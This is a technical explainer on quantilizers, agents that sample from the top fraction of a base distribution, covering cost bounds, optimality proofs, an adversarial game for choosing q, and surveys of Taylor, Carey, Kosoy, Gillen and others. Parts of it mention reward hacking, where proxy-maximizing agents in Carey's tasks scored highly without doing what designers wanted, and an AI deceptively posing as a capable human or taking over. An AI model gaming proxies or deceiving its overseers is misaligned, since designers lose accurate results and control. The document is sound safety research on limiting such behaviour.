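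Users can also weaken the bound by selecting among the agent's answers. If someone runs a 0.1-quantilizer five times and acts on the answer they like best, the cost of that answer is at most the total cost of all five, because costs are nonnegative. Its expected cost is therefore at most 5 × 10 = 50 times the expected cost under the base distribution.

### Which policies have the guarantee

We have shown that a policy whose probability ratios are all at most 1/q meets the cost bound for every non-negative c. Taylor proved the converse in a 2015 post, that any policy meeting the bound for every such c has no ratio above 1/q.

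Suppose some policy P meets the bound for every cost function but takes one action, a*, too often, so that P(a*) > γ(a*)/q. Let the cost of a* be 1/γ(a*) and the cost of every other action be 0. The base distribution's expected cost is then γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1, so the bound is 1/q. But the policy's expected cost is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q. This contradicts the assumption that P meets the bound.

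The proof divides by γ(a*), so an action that γ never produces needs separate treatment. If only such an action has a nonzero cost, the expected cost under γ is 0, however large that cost is. No multiple of 0 can bound the expected cost of a policy that takes the action, so the policy has no guarantee at any factor. Carey points out that when the actions form a continuum, each one has probability 0 under γ, so an agent that settles on a single action has no bound on its expected cost, however reasonable that action looks.

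The worst case can be pictured as an opponent who sees the policy and then assigns costs to actions, keeping the expected cost under γ at or below k. Adding one unit of cost to action a raises the expected cost under γ by γ(a) and the policy's expected cost by P(a), so the policy's expected cost rises P(a)/γ(a) times as much. The opponent therefore does best by putting all the cost on an action with the highest ratio, which makes the policy's expected cost k times that ratio. Against the 0.1-quantilizer with k = 1, either a cost of 100 on Z or a cost of 25 on Y leads to an expected cost of 10.

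The largest ratio is therefore the policy's cost factor, the smallest number that we can multiply by the base cost to get at least the policy's cost for every cost function c. We can calculate it from the probabilities alone, without knowing c. The next table gives the cost factor for several ways of choosing among the five actions.

| Policy | Cost factor | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate | 1 | 0 |
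| Quantilize, q = 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Maximize one time in ten, otherwise imitate | 10.9 | 2.39 |
| Choose Z, Y or X with equal chances | 33.3 | 3.51 |
| Maximize | 100 | 4.61 |

In this table, an agent that maximizes one time in ten and otherwise imitates is nearly as cautious as a 0.1-quantilizer, but only because Z is fairly common under γ. If Z had a probability of one in a million, the occasional maximizer would still take it at least one time in ten. Its cost factor would then be about 100,000, while the 0.1-quantilizer's would still be at most 10.

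The converse requires the bound to hold for every non-negative c, including costs entirely on one rare action. A designer who could rule out such costs could choose from more policies. For example, if no action in A could do more than five times the average harm under γ, then every policy, even a maximizer, would have an expected cost of at most five times the base cost. The limit on ratios is needed when a few actions that people rarely take could be far worse than anything they normally do.

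The last column of the table gives the natural logarithm of the cost factor, which information theorists call the Rényi divergence of order infinity:

D∞(P‖γ) = ln max P(a)/γ(a)

Rényi divergences measure how far one probability distribution departs from another. Those of finite order take a kind of average of the ratios of all the actions, so modest ratios elsewhere can offset a very high ratio on one action. The divergence of order infinity depends only on the largest ratio. It is 0 for an imitator, at most ln(1/q) for a q-quantilizer, and infinite for any policy that sometimes takes an action to which γ gives no probability.

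## Why no other policy with the same guarantee does better

Many policies have a cost factor of at most 10, including a 0.5-quantilizer and an imitator, whose factor is 1. Imitation is enough if the designer only wants a low cost factor. The reason to quantilize instead is to get the most utility possible for whatever cost factor the designer is willing to accept.

The case for quantilizers consists of two claims. The first is that, for a fixed q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility, as measured by U, of all policies with a cost factor of at most 1/q. The second is that, when the cost budget k is fixed and policies may have any cost factor, the policy with the highest guaranteed true utility, U − c, is a quantilizer whose q depends on k.

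### The best policy for a given cost factor

A policy with a cost factor of at most 1/q gives no action a probability above γ(a)/q. In the five-action example with q = 0.1, Z can have a probability of at most 0.1 and Y at most 0.4. The limits for X, W and V are 1.5, 3 and 5, which have no effect because no probability exceeds 1.

The designer has a total probability of 1 to distribute within these limits. Each 0.01 of probability placed on Z adds 0.1 to the expected utility, compared with 0.07 for Y, 0.04 for X, 0.02 for W and 0.01 for V. The designer should therefore give Z as much probability as its limit allows, then do the same for Y, and put the remaining 0.5 on X, which is what the 0.1-quantilizer does.

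Any change that the guarantee allows lowers the expected utility. For example, moving 0.1 of the probability from Y to W lowers it by 0.1 × (7 − 2) = 0.5, from 5.8 to 5.3. Moving probability to actions with higher utility would raise it, but Z and Y already have as much probability as the guarantee allows.

To prove this for any set of actions, let Q be the q-quantilizer, let P be any other policy within the limits, and let t be the lowest score among the actions that Q sometimes takes. Then for every action a,

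(Q(a) − P(a)) × (U(a) − t) ≥ 0

If a scores above t, then Q gives it the full γ(a)/q and P can't give it more, so neither bracket is negative. If a scores below t, then Q never takes it, so neither bracket is positive and the product is again at least 0. If a scores exactly t, the product is 0. When we add up these products over all the actions, t drops out because the probabilities of both policies add up to 1. What remains is

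E_Q[U] − E_P[U] ≥ 0

The two sides are equal only if P and Q assign the same probability to every action that doesn't score exactly t. Any best policy therefore matches the quantilizer, except possibly in how it divides probability among the actions that score exactly t.

The next table takes four policies from the earlier table of cost factors and compares each with the quantilizer that has the same factor.

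| Policy | Cost factor | Expected utility | Expected utility of the quantilizer with this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate | 1 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Maximize one time in ten, otherwise imitate | 10.9 | 2.87 | 5.96 |
| Choose Z, Y or X with equal chances | 33.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Maximize | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The imitator and the maximizer match their quantilizers because they are quantilizers, with q = 1 and q = 0.01. The occasional maximizer does worst. Its cost factor is so high only because of Z, and it leaves Y, X and W with ratios of 0.9 when it could have raised Y's to 10.9 without weakening its guarantee.

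The same result is well known in finance. A portfolio's conditional value at risk (CVaR) is its average loss in, say, the worst 5 percent of cases. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) proves that this average equals the highest expected loss under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it was originally. The proof splits ties at the threshold, as Taylor's formula does. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) gives the result for a general limit C in place of 20 and treats it as standard. If we replace losses with scores and C with 1/q, the CVaR is the expected utility of a q-quantilizer.

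One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction on LessWrong, considers this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work. Keeping an AI's behaviour close to a safe policy is now common in the training of language models, so that idea alone no longer distinguishes quantilizers. The result applies when a designer can specify a policy known to be safe but knows nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. The commenter thinks such a designer might as well use something like a quantilizer.

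A designer who knows something about the cost may do better. Suppose Z does 100 units of harm and the other actions do none. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected true utility is then 5.8 − 10 = −4.2. An agent that takes Y with probability 0.4 and X with probability 0.6 has the same cost factor, but its expected true utility is 5.2 because it never takes Z.

### Why the quantilizer keeps the very top

That agent is a 0.1-quantilizer moved down the ranking, so it skips the top 0.01 of the base distribution and samples from the next 0.1. Extremal Goodhart seems to be a reason to do this, since the highest scores are the most likely to be badly wrong. Another commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10 percent.

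Moving the slice down the ranking doesn't improve the guarantee, because any slice of width q has a cost factor of 1/q if at least one action lies wholly inside it. The agent that skips Z still takes Y ten times as often as the imitator does. If Y has a hidden cost of 25 and the other actions are harmless, the agent's expected cost is 0.4 × 25 = 10, the same as for the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. Its expected utility is 5.2, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary quantilizer, so skipping Z lowers expected utility by 0.6 without improving the worst case.

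The designer could also discard the top without adding anything at the bottom, but this raises the cost factor. If the 0.1-quantilizer drops Z and keeps the other 0.09, Z's probability goes to Y and X, and the cost factor rises to 1/0.09 = 11.1. The expected utility is 5.33, so this agent has both a weaker guarantee and a lower score than the original. A thinner cut makes less difference. Discarding the top 0.1 percent of γ from a 0.1-quantilizer raises the cost factor from 10 to 10.1 and changes about one choice in a hundred. This may be a reasonable trade if the designer suspects that the disasters are concentrated in that thin layer.

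Someone replying to the commenter doubted that the suggestion would help much in practice, because the lower region would usually contain bad actions too. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says instead that the cut would likely make a quantilizer-like system safer, but that proving this would probably require many extra assumptions about the utility function or the base distribution. The two answers differ on where harmful actions tend to be, and the quantilizer's guarantee makes no assumption about that.

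An agent that always takes one action, say the one at the 99th percentile, does no better than a quantilizer with the same cost factor, which chooses at random. Always taking X gives a cost factor of 1/0.15 = 6.67 and an expected utility of 4, while a quantilizer with that cost factor gets 5.2. The two are this close only because X is common under γ. If the actions are detailed plans, any particular plan may have a probability of one in a billion, and an agent that always chose it would have a cost factor of a billion, even if the plan's score were moderate.

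Cutting off the top can help when the designer knows something about how the errors are distributed. Suppose tests show that Z's score is 8 too high on average and the other actions' scores are accurate. Z's corrected score is 2, the same as W's. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks by the corrected scores takes Y with probability 0.4 and X with probability 0.6, so it behaves like the agent that skips Z. Its expected corrected score is 5.2, compared with 5.0 for the original quantilizer. The designer doesn't need a new rule for cutting off the top, because correcting U has the same effect.

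Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, studies a more general case. There the designer has a probability distribution for the true utility of each plan, so some estimates are more precise than others. Gillen measures how reliable these distributions are by the density they assign to the true utility, and assumes that

E_γ[−log φ(V(a) | a)] ≤ B

where V(a) is the true utility of plan a and φ(V(a) | a) is the density that the designer's distribution for a assigns to it. A low density means that the true utility came as a surprise, so B limits the average surprise over ordinary plans. For a precise estimate, even a small error is very surprising. For a vague one, the true utility can be far below the estimate without much surprise. If the estimates become vaguer towards the top of the ranking, the highest-scoring plans can therefore have a worse worst case than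 plans slightly below them.

Gillen computed the best policy numerically for invented examples and found that it sometimes excludes the actions with the highest estimated utility, because those estimates are too noisy. Gillen agrees that the best policy is always a quantilizer if the designer knows only a limit on the average size of the error, as Taylor assumed. A designer therefore needs evidence that the errors grow faster at the top than a limit on their average would suggest to justify excluding those actions.

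A designer who knew the exact distributions of the true utilities and the errors could drop the randomness too, by calculating the expected true utility of each action and always taking the best one. But small mistakes about these distributions, particularly about how common extreme values are, can change the answer a lot, and few designers will know the distributions that precisely.

### The game against an adversary

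So far, q has been fixed in advance. Gillen objects to choosing q by deciding how much expected cost to accept, because the designer doesn't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. Taylor's January 2016 post starts instead from the average error of the score on ordinary actions, which a designer has more hope of estimating.

Let f(a) be the true utility of action a. The designer assumes that

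E_γ[|U − f|] ≤ k

The agent commits to a policy P. An adversary who knows P then chooses f, subject to this condition, to make the agent's expected true utility as low as possible. The agent draws its action from P only after f is chosen.

The adversary never sets f(a) above U(a), because that would help the agent and use up some of the permitted error. We can therefore write f as U − c, where c is never negative and E_γ[c] is at most k. The agent's problem is to find the policy P with the highest value of

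min over c of E_P[U − c]

This minimum is the policy's guaranteed value. The adversary is only a way of calculating it. If the real costs average at most k under γ, whatever their source, the agent can't do worse than it would against the adversary.

Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which has a true utility of 0. The agent chooses a probability of acting, and its overall guarantee is that probability times the guaranteed value of its policy. The agent should therefore always act if the guaranteed value is positive and do nothing if it is negative.

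Vanessa Kosoy, in a post that the mild optimization index on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates to 12 April 2018, describes the same game with different units. Her adversary chooses a non-negative cost C with an average of at most 1 under γ, and the agent maximizes its guaranteed value of

E_P[U − ηC]

The constant η (eta) determines how much a unit of cost matters. Since ηC averages at most η under γ, ηC takes the place of c, and η takes the place of k. Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount by which U overestimates the true utility on actions drawn from γ, counting underestimates as zero. The guaranteed value is then a lower bound on the agent's expected true utility, even if U underestimates the true utility of some actions.

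Kosoy compares this game with the fixed-q problem, in which the agent maximizes expected utility subject to a limit on its worst-case cost. She calls the two almost equivalent, because a solution to either is a policy whose expected utility can't be raised without raising its worst-case cost, and whose worst-case cost can't be lowered without lowering its expected utility. In the fixed-q problem the designer sets the limit directly, while in the game the designer chooses η, which determines how much cost counts against utility, and the limit follows from that choice.

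To solve the game, recall that the adversary does best by putting the whole budget on an action with the highest probability ratio. This gives

guaranteed value of P = E_P[U] − k × (cost factor of P)

All policies with the same cost factor lose the same amount in the worst case, so the one with the highest expected utility is best. By the fixed-q result, that policy is a quantilizer, so for any policy, some quantilizer has a guaranteed value at least as high. Carey's proof works the same way. He takes an arbitrary policy, sets 1/q to its highest probability ratio, puts the hidden cost on the action with that ratio, and shows that the resulting q-quantilizer does at least as well. A policy that sometimes takes an action with zero probability under γ has no guaranteed value.

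### Solving the game

The agent now only has to choose q. The q-quantilizer has expected utility u(q) and worst-case cost k/q, as long as q is not so small that the cost factor falls below 1/q. For the five actions and a budget of k = 0.18, the guaranteed values are as follows.

| q | Expected utility u(q) | Worst-case cost k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (maximizer) | 10 | 18 | −8 |
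| 0.02 | 8.5 | 9 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 1 (imitator) | 2.08 | 0.18 | 1.9 |

The highest guaranteed value is 4, and every q from 0.05 to 0.20 reaches it. The maximizer has by far the highest score but by far the lowest guarantee, because the adversary can put a cost of 18 on Z. The adversary can reduce the imitator's value by only 0.18, but the imitator's score is low to begin with.

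We can also find the answer without trying different values of q. Choose a threshold t so that

E_γ[max(U − t, 0)] = k

To calculate the left side, take the amount by which each action's score exceeds t, count it as 0 if the action scores below t, and average these amounts using the probabilities in γ. At t = 4, Z exceeds the threshold by 6 and Y by 3, so the average is

0.01 × 6 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.18

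This equals the budget, so t is 4, which is also the highest guaranteed value in the table. The two agree because the adversary can keep every policy to at most t, and a quantilizer can guarantee t.

The adversary can use the cost c(a) = max(U(a) − t, 0), which is allowed because the threshold t was chosen to make its expected value under γ exactly k. The table shows the result for the five actions.

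| Action | U | γ | Adversary's cost c | U − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 4 |
| Y | 7 | 0.04 | 3 | 4 |
| X | 4 | 0.15 | 0 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| V | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

No action has a true utility above 4, so no policy can have an expected true utility above 4 against this adversary.

The agent can use a quantilizer whose cutoff falls at the threshold, so that it includes every action above t and nothing below t. Its q is the probability under γ of scoring above t, plus any share of the probability of scoring exactly t. It takes each action above t with probability γ(a)/q, so its expected utility exceeds t by

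(1/q) × E_γ[max(U − t, 0)] = k/q

The worst-case cost is also k/q, so the two amounts cancel and the guaranteed value is exactly t. In the example, Z and Y score above 4 and have a combined probability of 0.05, while X scores exactly 4 and has a probability of 0.15. The agent can include all, part or none of X, so every q from 0.05 to 0.20 is equally good.

Under the adversary's cost, the score is accurate up to t and everything above t is error. Z scores 6 points higher than X but is no better. This is a simple form of extremal Goodhart, in which a higher score stops meaning a better result past some point. Here, though, the designer's budget determines that point. A larger k lets the adversary lower t, which makes more of the ranking worthless.

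A maximizer would also get 4 in this world, since Z is as good as Y or X. But the adversary sees the policy first and would move all the cost to Z, leaving the maximizer with −8. Moving the cost doesn't help against the 0.1-quantilizer, because it chooses among its actions in proportion to γ. Putting a cost of 18 on Z, putting a cost of 4.5 on Y, or using the costs in the table would each use the whole budget and reduce the agent's expected true utility by 1.8.

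A similar game can describe other agents that stay close to a base distribution. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) studies agents that are penalized for moving away from a starting policy, with the distance measured differently. It shows that such an agent acts as if it faced an adversary whose own penalty grows exponentially with the costs it imposes. That adversary's best strategy makes all of the agent's actions equally good. The quantilizer's adversary does this only for actions that score at least t. It imposes no costs on lower-scoring actions because the agent never takes them.

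The threshold calculation also follows from an identity in risk management. *Support Vector Regression* (2022) gives a formula that relates the average excess of a loss over a threshold to its CVaR. In the notation used here, the formula becomes

E_γ[max(U − t, 0)] = max over q of q × (u(q) − t)

If the left side equals k, then q × (u(q) − t) is at most k for every q and equals k for at least one q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives u(q) − k/q ≤ t, with equality for at least one q. So t is the highest value that any quantilizer can guarantee. *Biased Mean Quadrangle and Applications* (2026) credits Rockafellar and Royset with an equivalent formula from 2014, a year before Taylor proposed the quantilizer.

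### How the best q depends on the budget

The same calculation gives the best q for any budget. We lower t from the highest score until the average excess reaches k. The results for the five actions are as follows.

| Cost budget k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | 0.01 | 10 − 100k |
| 0.03 to 0.18 | 0.05 | 7.6 − 20k |
| 0.18 to 0.58 | 0.2 | 4.9 − 5k |
| 0.58 to 1.08 | 0.5 | 3.16 − 2k |
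| 1.08 or more | 1 | 2.08 − k |

Where two rows meet, their two values of q and every q between them are equally good. For example, at k = 0.03, any q from 0.01 to 0.05 guarantees 7. This is why Kosoy calls the two problems only almost equivalent. A 0.1-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all policies with a cost factor of at most 10, but it is optimal in the game only when k is exactly 0.18. If the budget is slightly smaller, the best choice is q = 0.05, and if it is slightly larger, q = 0.2.

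If the actions form a continuum, the best q changes smoothly. In Taylor's game of naming a number between 0 and 1, with a uniform γ, the average excess over t is (1 − t)²/2. Setting this equal to k gives

q = √(2k) and t = 1 − √(2k)

for budgets up to 0.5. With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.9. To justify a q of 0.01, the designer would need a budget of 0.00005, which is 100 times smaller. In this game, making q ten times smaller always requires a score that is 100 times more accurate.

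Maximizing is the best policy if k is small enough. For the five actions, k must be at most 0.03, which is Z's probability under γ (0.01) times its lead over Y (3). If Z's probability were one in a million, k would have to be at most 0.000003. With a continuum of actions and a score that has a highest possible value, no positive k is small enough, because the worst-case cost k/q grows without limit as q approaches zero, while u(q) does not.

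At the other end, the best policy is to imitate. This happens when t falls to the lowest score of any action that γ produces, so that the agent has no reason to exclude anything. Every action then scores at least t, and the average excess is simply the mean of U minus t. So q = 1 is best whenever

k ≥ E_γ[U] − min U

where the minimum is over the actions with nonzero probability under γ. For the five actions, this is 2.08 − 1 = 1.08. If all the actions have nearly the same score, the right side is close to zero and even a small budget makes imitation best. In that case, ranking the actions gains almost nothing and still exposes the agent to hidden costs.

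If the agent can also do nothing, as in Taylor's version, it should act only if t is positive. For the five actions, t reaches 0 at k = 2.08, which is the imitator's expected utility. If k is larger, the possible hidden harm of ordinary behaviour outweighs its known benefit, and no way of selecting among ordinary actions can guarantee a positive result.

This all assumes that the designer knows k. Gillen suggests measuring the utility estimate's reliability on examples that the developers did not use to build it, then adding a statistical margin. Theoretical limits on the error also exist, but they can be loose. One that Gillen mentions puts an image classifier's error rate at no more than about 16 percent, when the estimated true rate is 1.8 percent. Measurement works best when the estimate can't be very wrong about any single action. Gillen puts true utility on a scale from 0 to 1, so if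 the estimates are on the same scale, a rare action that the examples miss can add little to the average error. Without such a limit, the measured k could be far too low.

Overestimating k is less dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the designer of the five-action agent believes that k is 0.18, which makes q = 0.05 and q = 0.2 equally good, and has to pick one of them. If k is really 0.1, q = 0.05 guarantees 5.6 and q = 0.2 guarantees 4.4, so the cautious choice gives up 1.2. If k is really 1, q = 0.05 guarantees only −12.4, while q = 0.2 guarantees −0.1. At worst, an overestimate turns the agent into an imitator or, if doing nothing is an option, stops it from acting. An underestimate can lead the designer to choose a very small q, and the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q.

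## What the parameter q trades

A designer who knows the cost budget k can calculate the best q. Most designers will have only a rough idea of k, but they can still work out what they would gain and risk by lowering q. The agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, so halving q always doubles this limit. Halving q may also double the expected utility, or it may add almost nothing, depending on the spread of scores under γ.

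### Utility gained under different spreads

The next table gives a quantilizer's expected utility for three distributions of U. In the uniform distribution, every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The normal distribution is the bell curve, and its column is in standard deviations above the mean. The exponential distribution has a mean of 1 and no highest score, but high scores are much rarer than low ones.

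| q | Cost ceiling | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.755 | 3.30 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.665 | 5.61 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 3.367 | 7.91 |

If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent at q = 0.1 already gets nine tenths of the expected utility that selection could add. Lowering q to 0.001 adds less than 0.05 to its expected utility and raises the ceiling on its expected cost from 10 to 1,000 times that of the base distribution.

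With normal scores, the gains shrink more slowly. The first tenfold cut in q adds 1.755 standard deviations, the next 0.910 and the one after that 0.702. With exponential scores, the expected utility is 1 + ln(1/q), so every tenfold cut adds the same 2.30, while the ceiling rises by 9, then 90, then 900.

Lowering q raises the expected utility more when a few actions score far above the rest. Suppose the probability of scoring above x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. The expected utility is then 2/√q, which is 6.3 at q = 0.1, 20 at q = 0.01 and 63 at q = 0.001. Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the expected utility by about 3.16.

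If U is never negative, lowering q can't raise expected utility by a larger factor than it raises the ceiling on expected cost. The proof of the cost bound works for any non-negative function of the action, so it also applies to U. A quantilizer's expected utility is therefore at most 1/q times the imitator's, and halving q can at most double it.

These gains are all measured by U, so a few badly overrated actions would produce the same pattern as a few excellent ones.

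### Why q near zero is almost never best

In a post dated 5 February 2019 on LessWrong, Carey asked whether a q close to 0 could ever give the best guarantee. He concluded that, for any positive cost budget k, this would more or less require U to have an infinite mean under γ, which he considered pathological.

To see why, write the guaranteed value of a q-quantilizer as

u(q) − k/q = (q × u(q) − k)/q

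where u(q) is its expected utility. The product q × u(q) is the amount that the top q of actions contributes to the mean of U under γ. With exponential scores, for example, the whole distribution has a mean of 1. The top tenth contributes 0.33 of this, the top hundredth 0.056 and the top thousandth 0.0079. If the mean is finite, the contribution shrinks towards zero as q does, so at some point it falls below k. From there on, the guaranteed value is negative, and dividing by an ever smaller q makes it worse without limit. If k is 0.01, the guaranteed value at q = 0.001 is already 7.91 − 10 = −2.09.

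If the mean is infinite, u(q) is infinite for every q, so the formula gives no reason to prefer a small q over a large one. The argument assumes that the actions form a continuum. With discrete actions, as in the five-action table, a small enough k can still justify maximizing.

Carey describes the favourable case as one with a "sweet-spot" of actions that are fairly common under γ but much better than average. Without one, imitation gives the best guarantee. In the table of spreads, uniform scores give the designer most of the benefit at q = 0.1, but a task in which only one attempt in a million is better than the rest gives no benefit until the ceiling is close to a million.

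Carey also tested several values of q, which he calls the agent's leniency. The agents had a proxy score, but he judged them by a separate measure of what a designer wanted. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot scored points for leaning forward, but the real aim was for it to stay up and travel. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer did much better than an imitator of all 3,835 recorded attempts. Larger values of q brought little improvement.

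On the other two tasks, Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator when judged by the real aim rather than the proxy. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right, while the real aim was to finish quickly. In pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Lowering q raised the proxy score in Hopper and Mountain Car, but there was no clear trend in pinball. Agents trained to maximize the proxy did worse than the quantilizers on all three tasks because they found ways to score highly without doing what the designer wanted.

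These results are weak evidence about the rule itself, because Carey repeated each setting only five times and a network trained on four pinball recordings may play badly for reasons unrelated to q. The results do show that a smaller q can fail to produce even the higher score that the theory predicts if the agent learns the selected behaviour from too few examples.

### Rare successes and rare catastrophes

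Many tasks, such as finding a correct proof or a drug that works, are scored only as success or failure. For these tasks, we can describe the tradeoff that q controls with two probabilities. Let s be the probability that an action drawn from γ succeeds, and let r be the probability that it causes a catastrophe.

Suppose the agent can tell which actions would succeed and ranks them all above the failures. As long as q is at least s, the top q includes every success, so the agent succeeds with probability s/q. By the event form of the bound, it causes a catastrophe with probability at most r/q. If the designer sets q equal to s, the agent always succeeds, and the probability of catastrophe is at most

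r/s

If one ordinary attempt in a thousand at a task succeeds and one in a million is catastrophic, then s = 0.001 and r = 0.000001.

| q | Probability of success | Ceiling on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |

At q = 0.001 the agent always succeeds, and the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a thousand. Lowering q further raises the ceiling on that chance without making success more likely. A designer who overestimates the task's difficulty may set q too low in this way. Underestimating the difficulty leaves q larger than s, with the milder consequence that the agent sometimes fails.

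In every row down to q = 0.001, the success probability is 1,000 times the ceiling on catastrophe. Changing q within this range multiplies both by the same factor, so it cannot improve their ratio, which depends on the task and on γ. People face the same ratio without any AI. If they kept attempting this task until somebody succeeded, they would need 1,000 attempts on average, and the expected number of catastrophes along the way would be 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, the same as the quantilizer's ceiling at q = 0.001.

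Now suppose that only one attempt in a million succeeds and one in a hundred thousand is catastrophic. Then r/s is 10 and the bound is uninformative, as it is whenever r is at least as large as s. An agent that takes only successful actions may still be safe, because it never causes a catastrophe if none of those actions is catastrophic. But γ is also consistent with all of them being catastrophic, so the theorem can't rule that out. Raising q to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.01, but the agent then succeeds only once in a thousand attempts.

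The guarantee is therefore useful for tasks that the base distribution achieves much more often than it causes disaster. How much more often depends on how bad the disaster would be. Let a success be worth B and let a catastrophe cost L. If the probability of catastrophe is at its ceiling, the agent's expected value for any q from s to 1 is

(s × B − r × L)/q

With s = 0.001 and r = 0.000001, this is positive only if the catastrophe is less than 1,000 times as bad as the success is good. That might hold if the catastrophe is a trading agent losing its firm some money. But a financial crisis is far more than 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary day's profit is good, so if the agent could set one off while earning that profit, r would have to be many orders of magnitude smaller.

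Routine work often meets the condition. People write working software and plan delivery routes all the time, and hardly any of their attempts could lead to a disaster. The condition is harder to meet for work that people can't yet do. In a LessWrong post dated 18 July 2022, Adam Jermyn considers a language model that produces what a good human would write when given a task. Under this base distribution, a single sample is very unlikely to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry or to take over the world. Taking the best of a great many samples makes a solution more likely, and may make a takeover more likely too. The model might write as a biologist more capable than any who has lived, or as a deceptive AI posing as one.

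Jermyn also considers changing γ by asking the model for the work of an unusually capable person. This raises s without lowering q. It may raise r as well, because a more capable person can do more damage, for example by inventing something that makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. The change helps only if it raises s by a larger factor than r.

A base distribution can also be safe but useless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent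 robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise.

For a quantilizer whose base distribution is random joint movements, r and s would both be tiny, and the bound depends on their ratio. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Similarly, the five-action agent's guaranteed value is highest at a q somewhere between imitating and maximizing. In both cases, the proof shows that a good intermediate setting exists, but the designer still has to find it.

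### Bits of selection

We can also measure q in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is enough to narrow a set of equally likely options to half. Keeping the top eighth of a distribution means halving it three times, so q = 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits of selection. In general, the number of bits is

log₂(1/q)

The number of bits, log₂(1/q), is about 6.6 for q = 0.01, 10 for q = 0.001 and 20 for q = 0.000001. Each extra bit doubles the bound on expected cost. With exponentially distributed scores, each bit also adds 0.69 to the expected utility, so expected utility grows linearly with the number of bits while the bound grows exponentially.

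In these units, the condition on r and s depends on the difference between two numbers of bits. In the example, reaching the successes takes 10 bits, because s is one in a thousand, and reaching an event as rare as the catastrophes takes 20. The difference is 10 bits, so the ceiling is 1 halved ten times, or about one in a thousand. If catastrophes are only as rare as successes, the difference is zero and there is no guarantee.

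In the LessWrong post "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output" (16 November 2021), itaibn0 argues that quantilizers achieve nothing new. The post compares a quantilizer that keeps the top 2⁻ⁿ of its base distribution with a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits, and claims that the two perform equally well at any goal, give or take a constant number of bits.

One half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer, which outputs the best strategy that n bits can specify. Suppose that γ gives each n-bit strategy a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. The optimizer's choice then has enough probability to fill the top 2⁻ⁿ of γ by itself, so the quantilizer, which samples from that top fraction, can't pick a strategy that scores worse.

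Conversely, suppose a fixed program prints an endless list of strategies drawn pseudo-randomly from γ. About one entry in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such entry will almost certainly appear within a few times 2ⁿ places. Stating its position takes only slightly more than n bits. With a few more bits to refer to the program, the optimizer can specify that entry, and it will output a different strategy only if that strategy scores higher.

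When scores are spread exponentially, a quantilizer and an optimizer can have similar average scores. An optimizer with 10 bits can pick the best of 1,024 random strategies, which scores 7.51 on average. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 averages 7.93, and an optimizer with 11 bits averages 8.20.

The author considers quantilizers a failure because people at MIRI had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally not satisfied with it.

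Both halves of the argument compare the agents by U, the score they try to raise. But the case for quantilizers is about the cost c, and two agents with equal scores can do very different amounts of harm. Whether they have similar upper bounds on cost depends on γ.

The objection is a good one for the kind of γ that the post assumes, where every n-bit strategy has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The optimizer's cost factor is then about 2ⁿ, because no strategy available to it is rarer than that, so it has roughly the same guarantee as the quantilizer. But the guarantee is of little use for either of them. If n bits can specify a catastrophic strategy, that strategy also has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, which makes r at least roughly as large as q.

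A human base distribution is different because a strategy can be easy to specify even if people almost never use it. Suppose 30 bits are enough to specify a command that releases a destructive program, and a person would give that command once in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the command has the highest score, an optimizer with 30 bits of output gives it every time. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻³⁰ also applies 30 bits of selection, but it has to select from what people do, so it gives the command with a probability of at most about one in a million.

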